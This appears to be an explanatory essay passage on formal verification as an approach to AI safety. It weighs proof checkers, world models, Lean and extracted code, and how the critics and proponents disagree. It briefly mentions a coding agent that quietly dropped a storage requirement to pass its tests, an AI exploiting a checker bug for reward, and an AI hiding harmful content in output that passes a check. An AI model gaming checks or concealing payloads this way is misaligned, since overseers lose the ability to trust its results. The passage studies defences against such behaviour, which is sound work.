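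Even ordinary software is easy to under-specify. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed its tests but was useless. A formal proof would not have helped if the specification had also omitted storage.

A proof is also about symbols, so it covers a physical system only as well as the model describes that system. This limit is central to the criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Engineers used formal verification to check for internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars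 missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

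Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being precise. It only has to allow for everything that could really happen, as the wheeled-robot model described earlier does. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus is safe in this respect. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require a simulation of the whole body.

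This reduces the problem considerably but doesn't solve it. Ammann says the full system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers the biology behind such proposals far beyond the state of the art, partly because much of human RNA is still not understood. The property is also narrower than "harmless". Dickson points out that a test for whether a virus can enter cells by itself would not rule out someone inserting a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

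Small errors in a world model add up over time, like the small risks that some shields allow at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it should do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Ammann suggests keeping n small by limiting each guarantee to a short period and verifying the system again before it continues. A monitor could also compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a cautious backup controller when they differ.

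The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will help find proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon produce the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and search for surprising cases, while people check the results. She agrees that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach, because natural language is too open-ended for a safety specification. She instead recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. The poor fit with chatbots is a serious limitation for the extraction proposal, which is meant to cover general-purpose AI as well.

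### Finding and checking the proof

A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof or the code.

Dividing a proof into parts makes searching for it much easier. If each symbol has two possible values, a 40-symbol proof has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, candidates, while two separate 20-symbol proofs have only about two million in total. Programmers already divide large programs into functions that they can reason about separately, and these divisions suggest where to divide a proof about code.

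AI has become much better at proving things since 2023. Much of the evidence involves Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof. According to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and its models had worked on each result for about three hours on average. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that mathematicians have also relied on Lean for AI's most famous results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

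Lean can verify software too. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This property is unusually convenient because it is easy to state and doesn't require a model of the physical world. It doesn't guarantee that the program saves space, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what its author claims. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and says nobody has yet run them systematically on the OpenAI papers. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error, which a formal check should catch.

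The checker can also be wrong. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. An AI rewarded for passing the check might learn to exploit such a bug. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, though this helps only if the checker is correct.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful hostile AI may find out how. But the theorem does not ensure that the proof is short enough to find. Even a program with 64 bytes of memory can be in about 10¹⁵⁴ states, far too many to check one by one. They therefore suggest creating the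 code and the proof together, so that the code's structure keeps the proof manageable.

Sometimes the extracted code violates the property, as the first toy Pong tree did. A better prover then finds the fault sooner, but someone still has to repair the code.

The proof must also be about the system in use. Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them, or a chatbot on a remote server, matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. This suits software well, since a computer can check that the code it is about to run is the code in the proof. Users must still trust the hardware, and remote users also need evidence that the server performed the check.

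### Extracting only a component or a checker

A more modest version would replace only one narrow part of a system with extracted code. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this when they mention replacing networks in "key modules". The methods in earlier sections can extract code for a small controller, and its specification may be short.

The proof of such a component usually depends on assumptions about its inputs. For example, an extracted braking program might be proven to stop a car in time if its distance readings are accurate to within half a metre. If an unverified network estimates those distances from camera images, the guarantee doesn't cover the whole car. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that divide a safety property of the whole system into contracts between its parts. These contracts specify what each network has to achieve, but evidence that it does so is still needed.

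A proof checker needs even less extraction. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A small trusted program would check the proof before the action went ahead. Like a shield, the checker leaves the network unverified. It doesn't have to reproduce any of the network's skill, so engineers can write it by hand and may not need extraction at all. They still need a specification and a sound world model, because the proofs refer to both.

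Extraction could be useful when a network has learned the check, such as how to recognise dangerous DNA sequences. But the extracted checker would need a specification that doesn't come from the network, because a proof that the two always agree would only show that the checker makes the same mistakes.

An AI might also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of choice. Many practical tasks have more than one good solution, so she also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much choice the AI has.

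Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. He also argues that using verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Using a checker partly avoids this objection because the network still does the work, but the checker can approve only actions that someone can prove safe. A critic commenting on Ammann's essay asks what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, and how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Ammann's case depends on combining many narrow applications to cover a wide range of work, each with a world model and specification suited to its task.
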